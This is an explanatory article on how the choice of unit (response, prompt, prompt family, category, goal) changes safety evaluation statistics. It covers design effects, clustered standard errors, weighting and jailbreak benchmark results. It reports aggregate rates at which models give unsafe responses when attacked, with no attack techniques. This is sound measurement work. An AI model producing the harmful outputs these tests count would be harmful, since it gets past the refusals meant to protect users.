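# Choosing the unit of analysis in AI safety evaluations and the errors aggregation causes

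## What is counted in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI language model produces output that its developer wants it to withhold. The tester sends the model a set of prompts, records the responses and has a judge, either a person or another model, mark each response as acceptable or not. The tester usually reports an average of these marks, which can be taken over responses, prompts, groups of related prompts, categories of harm or whole models. The unit of analysis is whichever of these counts as one observation. The same responses can give very different numbers under different units, and a conclusion that holds for one unit may not hold for another.

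In July 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a model card (a developer's technical description of a model) for Claude 2. Anthropic ran the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur (2026) analyzes these figures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. This is informative about prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, at a setting that lets the model's answers vary between samples, so the judge scored 1,640 responses. Anthropic did not publish how many of those responses were harmful, and the number cannot be worked out from the four flagged prompts.

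Knowing that 4 of 328 prompts were flagged, with five responses sampled per prompt, barely constrains the rate of harmful responses. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. If it took three in five, each of the other 324 prompts could have drawn two harmful responses without being flagged, which raises the maximum to 668 of 1,640, or 41%. A rate of 41% is implausible, but only outside knowledge rules it out. Anthropic did note that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, so neither "safe" nor "always works" describes that prompt.

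The per-response rate is the closer of the two to what users experience, but it is missing. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, is even vaguer. It describes the model as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal evaluation, without giving a unit. If each vulnerable prompt used to fail every time and now fails half the time, the number of harmful responses halves, but the number of prompts that fail at least once in five samples barely changes. In nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none with enough information to tell how strongly related results are correlated.

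### The levels

Responses and prompts are two levels of a longer nesting. Tests add four more above them, and real use brings in conversations and users.

| Unit | What counts once |
|---|---|
| Response | One output that the model samples for one prompt |
| Prompt | One input text, with every response to it |
| Prompt family | All prompts made from one template, request or scenario |
| Category | All prompts about one type of harm |
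| Benchmark | A fixed collection of prompts with a scoring rule |
| Model | One system, with all its results |
| Conversation | One exchange between a user and a model, from first message to last |
| User | One person, with all their conversations over some period |

*BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, has 480 prompts but only 24 scenarios. Each scenario appears in 20 forms: four ways of asking, each in five rhetorical variants. Because the 20 versions of a scenario are related observations, the benchmark computes one failure rate per scenario and bases its main uncertainty estimates and model comparisons on those 24 rates. Treating the prompts as 480 separate observations would make differences between models look more certain than they are. Statisticians call the increase in an average's variance caused by related observations the design effect. *Correcting Prompt Dependence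 in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of related prompts in every benchmark it examined, and near-duplicates add little information beyond the first.

The choice of unit does not always change the main result much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on narrowly bad examples. It counts a prompt, its paraphrases, and all responses to them as one unit, which reduces 195 rows of data to 75 units in one measurement and 670 to 52 in another. One contrast in the paper is −1,636,160 by row and −1,593,247 by unit, a difference of under 3%. The apparent number of observations changes far more. In the first measurement, it is 2.6 times as large by row as by unit. The paper also reports that some of its probes were still analyzed by row, against its stated convention.

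Averages over a whole benchmark hide differences between categories. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models still refuse harmful requests after a change of style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 9.2% of the restyled prompts overall, but on 0% of those about indiscriminate weapons and 21.7% of those about financial advice.

Results are often recorded as a model, a benchmark name and a score, which makes it easy to lose detail about what was counted. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) criticises this custom and proposes that every score be recorded with a path through five levels, including the subset of the benchmark and the scoring rule. (It uses "family" to mean a group of related benchmarks, not a prompt family.) Publishing the individual results goes further because it lets readers regroup them. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* entry, in a Stanford database, provides individual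 results for 995 adversarial prompts and 81 models.

In an interactive attack, an expert tester may send a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply. Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial, called a campaign, and requires an independent repetition to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each message as a trial would inflate the sample size a hundredfold.

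In real use the gap between units is plain from figures that the developer of ChatGPT published. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These are rates of what users write, so they are not failures of the model, but the counting works the same way. A user enters the count after one such message, however many ordinary ones surround it. If two users in a thousand each write ten such messages among a hundred, the rate is 0.2% of users and 0.02% of messages. (The suicide figures also differ in definition. The one for messages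 is broader, so a like-for-like gap would probably be wider than threefold.)

The unit of a statistic can easily change when others report it. *ChatGPT*, a report on the same announcement by the German news site heise, changed 0.15% of users to 0.15% of weekly conversations, then multiplied that by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million conversations. The result is a number of users. Each of them had at least one such conversation, so there were at least 1.2 million such conversations, but OpenAI's figures do not give their share of all conversations.

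Developers still mix units, often for good reasons. In a 2026 system card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model took certain unwanted actions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (responses). To look for misleading behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them. A session can contain many completions. If every session had 200, a rate of 0.01% of completions could mean that 2% of sessions contain one unwanted action each, or that 0.01% of sessions contain an unwanted action in every completion. Customers can also be units. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 commentary on an earlier system card, reports that one safeguard triggered in 0.03% of queries and in 0.1% of organizations.

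### What the number is supposed to estimate

Which of these units is right depends on the estimand, the quantity the evaluators want to know, as distinct from the number they report. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to red teaming, the practice of testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. They say that to state an estimand, evaluators must specify what counts as an unwanted response, which population of harmful goals the prompts represent, what resources and constraints the attacker has, and how the results of single attempts combine into a success or a failure.

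The attack success rate, the most familiar number in the field, is ambiguous because it can mean the share of attempts or the share of attack goals that produce the unwanted behaviour, as scored by a judge. A goal is the underlying harmful request, which an attacker may try many times and in many forms. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name suggests a share of attacks, while the published figures are shares of goals. If an evaluation makes fifty attempts at each of ten goals, and six goals yield exactly one success each while the other four yield none, the attack success rate is 1.2% of attempts but 60% of goals. The first figure is the one-attempt rate, the chance that a single sampled response is a failure, averaged over the goals. The second is an any-success rate, which counts a goal as lost if any attempt at it works. Comparing one method's 60% with another's 1.2% would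 be like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, and a larger sample would not correct the mismatch.

The population of test cases matters as much as the unit. OpenAI's automated test scored a new version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the company's desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to draw a bad response, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The result therefore does not show that 9% of such conversations go wrong in use.

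How far a result applies to a single interaction also depends on the kind of conclusion. The simplest kind is a rate. If 2% of responses in a test are failures, a response drawn at random from that test has a 2% chance of being a failure, and the same holds in use to the extent that the test resembles use. The rate does not determine how likely a particular prompt is to fail, because it would be 2% whether every prompt failed one time in fifty or one prompt in fifty failed every time.

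An overall ranking of two models can be correct for a whole benchmark but wrong for a particular category. On the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 15.6% of restyled prompts and GPT-5.4 Mini on 22.5%. The gap was wider on weapons, where Opus failed on 0% and GPT-5.4 Mini on 33.3%. On financial advice, however, Opus did worse, failing on 34.8% against 23.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, so the overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for a financial service.

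Two quantities are associated when they move together, for instance when more severe prompts draw more severe responses. To test whether this holds for interactions, evaluators have to measure both quantities in each interaction. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), annotators rated the severity of every prompt and, independently, of its response, so each pair shows an escalation, a reduction or no change. Average prompt and response severities for each category would not show which prompt ratings went with which response ratings, and a pattern across the categories could not replace that information.

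### Two kinds of average

After choosing the unit and the population, the evaluator must still decide how much weight to give each category. A hypothetical test might have 100 prompts, with one response to each.

| Category | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Harassment | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Weapons | 5 | 2 | 40% |

An item-weighted average gives every prompt the same weight, so nine failures in 100 prompts make 9%. A category-weighted average gives every category the same weight, so category failure rates of 5%, 20% and 40% average to 21.7%. If there are $C$ categories, and category $c$ has $n_c$ prompts and failure rate $r_c$, the item-weighted average is $\sum n_c r_c / \sum n_c$ and the category-weighted average is $\sum r_c / C$. Both averages correctly summarize the same nine failures, but the category-weighted average is more than twice the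 item-weighted one.

Neither rate is the one users would encounter. If 95% of real requests in these categories concerned fraud, 4% harassment and 1% weapons, and the failure rate in each category stayed the same, the overall rate in use would be just under 6%. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which covers visibility in AI-generated answers rather than safety, provides a useful rule for such cases. If the evaluators fixed an outside population in advance, a different sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not the estimand. If the test set and its weights define the population, changing the weights changes the estimand. A developer who switches from item weights to category weights between two reports may therefore have changed the estimand as well as the estimate.

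Weighting categories equally gives nearly the same result as weighting prompts equally when the categories are similar in size. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, the equal-weighted average of the fifteen category rates is 9.3%, and the reported overall rate is 9.2%. The two figures could differ more if the benchmark's prompts were spread unevenly across categories.

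### Three errors and four views

Three errors can follow when people apply a conclusion from one level to another. The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. For example, someone might learn that categories with longer prompts have more failures and conclude that lengthening a prompt makes it more likely to fail. Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison or association holds in every subgroup but disappears or reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Leverage is how much one observation or small group can move an overall result. In the invented test, one more failure among the five weapons prompts would raise the category-weighted average from 21.7% to 28.3%, but the item-weighted average only from 9% to 10%.

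An evaluation's exposure to these errors depends on what its designers count as one observation. There are four main views. On the first, an observation is the whole benchmark, because people compare and choose whole models and need a single stable figure to do so. On the second, it is the prompt family, because twenty versions of one request are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. On the third, it is the single interaction, because any harm comes from a particular response to a particular person. On the fourth, it is the goal and all the attempts at it, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

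## The view that the benchmark average is the result

When a company adopts a model or a regulator approves one, the decision covers the whole model, so somebody has to combine the results on different prompts into one judgement. If the evaluators don't do it, each reader will, probably by giving the most weight to whichever results they noticed. An average over a fixed set of prompts combines the results by a rule that everyone can see.

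A shared set of prompts also makes models comparable. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced a Stanford project that runs many models on the same five safety benchmarks. They complained that developers who reported safety results mostly used narrow, idiosyncratic sets of tests. A review they cite found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, but evaluators of leading models were using only 12 of them in March 2024. When two developers choose their own tests, both can report good results and nobody can tell which model is safer. Using the same prompts and scoring rule also lets an outsider repeat the test, which should give about the same numbers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, expects policymakers and regulators to use such standardized metrics.

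Evaluators who report a single score must also settle trade-offs that they could leave open in a list of results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that the benchmarking company launched on December 1, 2026, to help people choose models. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. The index therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless requests of the same type, and gives the refusal rate more weight.

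### What identical prompts guarantee

Suppose evaluators give models A and B the same prompts and sample the same number of responses to each prompt from both models. Let $a_c$ and $b_c$ be their respective numbers of failures in category $c$, and let $N$ be the total number of responses from each model.

1. If $a_c < b_c$ in every category, then $\sum_c a_c < \sum_c b_c$.
2. Dividing both sides by the same $N$ gives $\sum_c a_c / N < \sum_c b_c / N$, so A also has the lower overall failure rate.

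The same argument works for category rates with any positive weights, as long as both models get the same weights. In HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, retrieved in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of Grok-4 on all five benchmarks. No choice of positive weights could put Grok-4 ahead overall. (If two models face different mixes of prompts, the guarantee fails and the pooled comparison can reverse.)

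Models can receive the same prompts under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers, because a motivated user could do the same. It therefore compares models as such a user would find them, and the safeguards a developer places around its model may account for part of any difference in scores.

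The converse of the result is false. A model with fewer failures overall need not have fewer in every category, as in this invented test with one response per prompt:

| Category | Prompts | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Weapons | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | 13 |

Model A has the lower average failure rate, 9% against 13%, but fails five times as often on weapons. Someone who sees only the averages cannot tell this case from one in which A is better at everything.

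### The benchmark itself, or prompts like it

The uncertainty of an average depends on whether it describes the prompts in the benchmark or a larger population that they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of test items. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The same average may be the best estimate of both, but the estimate of generalized accuracy has an additional source of error, because a different selection of items could have given a different score.

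The arithmetic is the same for failure rates. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a response to prompt $i$ fails, and suppose that evaluators sample $R$ responses to each of $N$ prompts. Write $v$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how unpredictable the responses to a single prompt are, and $s^2$ for the variance of the $p_i$, which measures how much prompts differ from each other. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the average under the two readings:

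$$\text{fixed benchmark: } \frac{v}{NR} \qquad\qquad \text{similar prompts: } \frac{s^2}{N} + \frac{v}{NR}$$

The additional term, $s^2/N$, is zero only if all prompts are equally difficult, so the interval for the fixed benchmark is almost always narrower. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces $v/(NR)$ but not $s^2/N$, which shrinks only when more prompts are added.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the other half. Every repetition then gives exactly 50%, so there is no sampling error for the fixed benchmark, although the score on a new set of problems could well be different.

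Many real results are close to this extreme. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. When they treated every run as an independent observation, the resulting interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new problems of the same kind. The correct interval was therefore about four times as wide for new problems as for the fixed set. With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The two formulas also apply to safety tests, but the factor of four may not, because these were tests of programming ability at one sampling setting.

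NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar prompts. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 prompts, and that each model either always fails a given prompt or never does. Model A fails 10 prompts and model B fails 16, including 5 that both fail. Repeating the test will always give 10% and 16%, so A is certainly better on this benchmark. But the models differ on only 16 prompts, with 11 favouring A and 5 favouring B. If the two were equally safe on the wider population, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on similar prompts runs from roughly −2 to 14 percentage points.

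Defenders of the benchmark average can choose the narrower interval openly. Ye considers the fixed benchmark the right target for comparing two models on the same problems or for auditing a fixed collection, since anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same problems. A standards body that wants to know whether a new version of a model has got worse on its official test is in this position. A company choosing a model usually isn't, because its customers will send other prompts. NIST notes that evaluators often want to make the broader claim, and for that they need the wider interval, or more assumptions. (Keller and colleagues recommend mixed statistical models, which can narrow the interval if their assumptions hold.)

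### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons released a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open-weight systems, three with at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and five with more. The benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards. The team sent every seed to every system unchanged, then transformed the seeds with known attacks and sent them again. It implemented twelve attacks but scored eleven, because the automated judge could not handle the twelfth properly.

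The judge marks a response as unsafe if it treats hazardous behaviour as acceptable or gives actionable help with it. For privacy and sexual content, only actionable help counts. The overall measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe responses to the plain prompts minus the share of safe responses under attack. Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

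| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
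| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| Overall | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

Rates of unsafe responses vary much more across hazards without an attack than under one. They range from 1.56% to 20.31% for plain requests, a thirteenfold difference, but only from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most refusals to overcome where systems refuse most plain requests. Sexual content goes against the overall increase, with fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. It started from the highest rate, so it had the least room to rise, but that doesn't explain why it fell.

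The panel's average gap of 7.57 points also hides a split between smaller and larger systems, so it describes neither group well. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, and the data can't show why. They may have recognized the attacks and refused, failed to understand the transformed prompts, or given disguised answers that the judge misread.

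The overall rates describe this benchmark, not hazardous requests in general. MLCommons tried about 12,000 candidate prompts on 12 systems and kept those that had drawn at least two unsafe responses. For each hazard, it then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most systems had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 that were clear and easy to transform. This is a sensible way to find prompts that can reveal the effect of an attack, but it does not produce a random sample of hazardous requests. Maple and colleagues also warn against reading the fall from 19.8 points in an earlier version as an improvement in safety, since the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

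Even on the fixed prompts, the rates depend on the judge. Measured against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses. It flagged only 18.65% even when the systems were under attack, so its accuracy must vary with the kind of response. To grade each system, MLCommons divides its unsafe rate by that of a reference system, which removes some of the error that all systems share but not the error that differs between them.

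### Choosing the weights

MLCommons chose 24 prompts for each hazard, so the item-weighted and category-weighted averages of its plain results are identical, and each hazard has a weight of one eleventh. A defamatory text therefore counts as much as help with a weapon. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, says that "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'" and that weights are value judgements whatever method produces them.

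With the published hazard rates, the size of the gap depends heavily on this judgement. Someone concerned only with violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation would find that the average rises from 3.5% to 16.4%, a gap of 13 points. For hate, privacy and sexual content, the average rises from 18.6% to 20.0%, a gap of 1.4 points. The direction of the overall result is much less sensitive to the weights. If the other ten hazards shared the remaining weight equally, sexual content would need more than 76% of the total to make the gap negative.

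Leaving a category out of the average gives it a weight of zero. MLCommons excludes specialized advice, such as medical or legal, because its standard requires only a disclaimer there, and anyone using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. Artificial Analysis starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and omits bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. Both choices are defensible, but a buyer worried about manipulation learns nothing about that risk from the Artificial Analysis index.

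An ordinary average lets good results make up for bad ones. In the HELM Safety scores from November 2025, Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1, although it scored only 0.40 on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Its other four scores were all 0.92 or higher. The average also gives the five benchmarks equal weight, and if two benchmarks measure the same thing, equal weights count it twice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models for the UK's AI Security Institute. It found that the benchmarks duplicate one another, and that three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm) explain most of the variation between models.

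The best reply to all this is that people can contest published weights. The OECD accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, but does not think this invalidates a composite score if the whole process is transparent. It recommends recalculating the ranking under other plausible weights to see how far it changes. Some AI evaluators already make this possible. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a benchmark for secure programming, weights medium-severity test cases at 1, high-severity at 2 and critical at 4, and also reports an unweighted score. *RePolicy* (2026), on a system that detects unsafe behaviour by AI agents, weights six benchmarks equally, although they range from 289 to 2,653 examples, and defines a separate pooled score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), on the EU's code of practice for AI, describes a dashboard that recalculates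 the score when readers set the weight of a model's capability relative to its safety.

This answers the objection that the weights are arbitrary, since critics can substitute their own. In the invented test with fraud and weapons, a critic could work out that A has the lower average only if weapons get less than a third of the weight. With equal weights, A's rate is 15% and B's is 10%. But the critic needs each model's results for each category to work this out. Burnell and colleagues would go further and publish results for every item.

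MLCommons publishes its hazard rates only as averages over all eight systems, so readers can reweight the hazards to recalculate the panel's result but not the ranking of the systems. One reason is that detailed results could help attackers. Another is that MLCommons will not publish results for single systems by hazard without margins of error. It cannot yet calculate satisfactory ones, partly because the judge makes errors and partly because all the attack prompts for a hazard, however many the team generates, derive from the same 24 seeds.

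## The view that the prompt family is the unit

People who want to count prompt families point to cases like the MLCommons benchmark, where all the attack prompts for a hazard were made from 24 seeds. When an evaluator writes a request and 24 variants of it, a model that refuses the original will probably refuse most of the variants too, and for the same reason. How much we can learn from the test about requests nobody wrote down therefore depends mainly on how many different requests the evaluator thought of, and much less on the total number of prompts.

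Treating the prompt family as the unit can leave the average failure rate unchanged. But it changes the margin of error, which can change the conclusion about whether one model is really safer than another.

### Why variants repeat each other

Paraphrases of a request share its subject, its purpose and usually whatever feature makes a model refuse. Translations differ only in language. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail in the others. Repeated samples share the entire prompt. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic guide to the statistics of model evaluations, Miller (2024) points out that the usual standard error assumes independent draws, and that pooling all the answers to all the questions violates this assumption.

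Every variant is still informative to someone who cares about the particular request it rewords. Twenty-five versions of one request give a much better estimate of that family's failure rate than one version does, and they can show whether a model still refuses when the request is reworded. But the extra versions add little evidence about other requests.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has $k$ families of $m$ prompts, so $n = km$ prompts in all, with one response to each. A response scores 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Each score has variance $\sigma^2$. Any two scores from the same family have correlation $\rho$, the intra-cluster correlation, and scores from different families are uncorrelated.

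1. The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the scores.
2. The $n$ variances add up to $n\sigma^2$.
3. Each prompt has $m-1$ relatives, and its covariance with each of them is $\rho\sigma^2$. Over all prompts these add $n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Pairs from different families add nothing.
4. The average is the total divided by $n$, so its variance is the sum divided by $n^2$:

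$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the bracket is the design effect.

Suppose an evaluation has 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, with a failure rate of 10%. The variance of a single score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard error for independent prompts is $\sqrt{0.09/500}$, or 1.3 percentage points. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. This multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{3.4}$, raising it to 2.5 points, and widens the 95% interval from about 7.4–12.6% to about 5.2–14.8%. The 500 prompts give about the same precision as 147 independent ones.

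Even a correlation of 0.1 can reflect large differences between families. In this example, the correlation would be 0.1 if half of the families had a failure rate of 0.5% and the other half had a rate of 19.5%.

Rearranging the formula shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{\rho}{k} + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

More prompts shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of families, so it sets a minimum standard error that extra variants cannot reduce. The comparison of designs below assumes a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1.

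| Families | Prompts per family | Total prompts | Design effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 25.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Writing ten times as many variants of the same 20 requests reduces the standard error by only about an eighth. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 100 requests reduces it by more than a third, with no additional responses to collect or judge. Generating variants automatically is easier than thinking of new requests, which probably explains why large benchmarks so often have few families.

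Repeated sampling is the same problem one level down, with each prompt as a family and its responses as the members. The formula reduces to the one already given for a population of similar prompts, $s^2/N + v/(NR)$, with $\rho = s^2/(s^2+v)$. Miller works out a case in which the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which makes the correlation $\rho$ one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

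### Grouping and clean results

The design effect adjusts a variance, but people often also put the effective sample size into formulas made for independent trials. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model when clustering matters. In that model, each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1), and the prompts within a family fail independently at that rate.

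The two methods can differ a lot when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator tests a model with a true failure rate of 1% on 500 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.7%. If they form 20 families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives 8.4%. The heuristic, which treats the 500 prompts as 147 independent ones, gives 23%. It adjusts the probability in the right direction but by far too much here. Under both methods, a clean result on related prompts is weaker evidence of safety than the same result on unrelated ones, because clustered failures are easier to miss altogether.

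### Clustered standard errors

The simple design effect assumes families of equal size and a known correlation. Real benchmarks rarely offer either. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that needs only the scores and a label saying which family each prompt belongs to:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{ord}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}}$$

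- $SE_{\text{ord}}$ is the ordinary standard error, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$, which treats every prompt as independent.
- $d_{ic}$ is the score on prompt $i$ in family $c$, minus the average over all $n$ prompts.
- The product $d_{ic}\,d_{jc}$ compares two different prompts from the same family. It is positive when both scores are above average or both are below, and negative when they fall on opposite sides.
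- The two sums run over every family and every ordered pair of prompts within it. Pairs from different families do not appear, because the method assumes that the families themselves are independent draws.
- Dividing by $n^2$ puts the sum on the same scale as the squared standard error.

With an overall failure rate of 10%, two failures in one family contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the sum. A failure and a pass contribute −0.09, and two passes contribute 0.01. If failures fell at random across families, these contributions would cancel on average and leave the ordinary standard error. If whole families failed or passed together, each family would count as one observation, which for the 20 families of 25 would raise the standard error from 1.3 points to about 6.7.

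Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. In DROP and RACE-H, a family is the set of questions about one passage of text. In MGSM, a family is one problem in all its languages.

| Test | Questions | Families | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
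| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring a ratio gives the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has only about a third as many questions, but they are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. This is partly because its families are smaller, averaging 3.3 questions against 16.4 in DROP, and scores within a family are also less correlated. If the families within each test were the same size, the ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H.

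These tests cover reading and arithmetic, on models from 2024 or earlier, and the ratios should not be applied to a safety benchmark or a current model. If a model refuses every harmful request, its results don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure. A model that fails on only one kind of request might have a very high correlation within families. Anyone with the individual results and family labels for another evaluation can still apply the method in a few lines of code.

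To compare two models on the same prompts, Miller applies the clustered formula to the difference between their scores on each prompt. This removes variation the models share, such as both scoring low on the same families. In an invented example from the paper, one model scores 75.3% on MGSM and the other 78.0%, each with an ordinary standard error of 0.9 points. If the 2,500 questions and the two scores are treated as independent, the 2.7-point difference is just significant. With the questions paired and clustered, the 95% interval for the difference is −6.1 to +0.7, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant.

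### Multilevel models

A clustered standard error corrects the uncertainty of one overall average. It says nothing about how each family did, and it needs enough families for the correction itself to be reliable. Multilevel models, also called hierarchical or mixed models, try to do both jobs by describing how the data arose. In a simple version, family $c$ has $m_c$ prompts and $y_c$ failures:

$$y_c \sim \text{Binomial}(m_c, p_c), \qquad \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \mu + u_c, \qquad u_c \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

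Each family has its own failure rate $p_c$. Modeling the log-odds of $p_c$ keeps the rate between 0 and 1. On that scale, $\mu$ is the value for a typical family, $u_c$ is how far family $c$ is from $\mu$, and $\tau$ measures how much families differ. The analyst estimates all of these together from the data.

Estimating each family's failure rate separately gives unstable results for small families, while giving every family the overall rate ignores real differences. A multilevel model fits the rates together and produces estimates between these two extremes, which is called partial pooling. The less data a family has, the closer its estimate is to the overall rate. For example, if the overall rate is 10% and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.1, a beta-binomial model gives a family with 8 failures in 25 prompts an estimated rate of 26%, compared with a raw rate of 32%. A family with 2 failures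 in 5 prompts has a higher raw rate, 40%, but an estimated rate of only 21%, because two failures could easily be due to chance.

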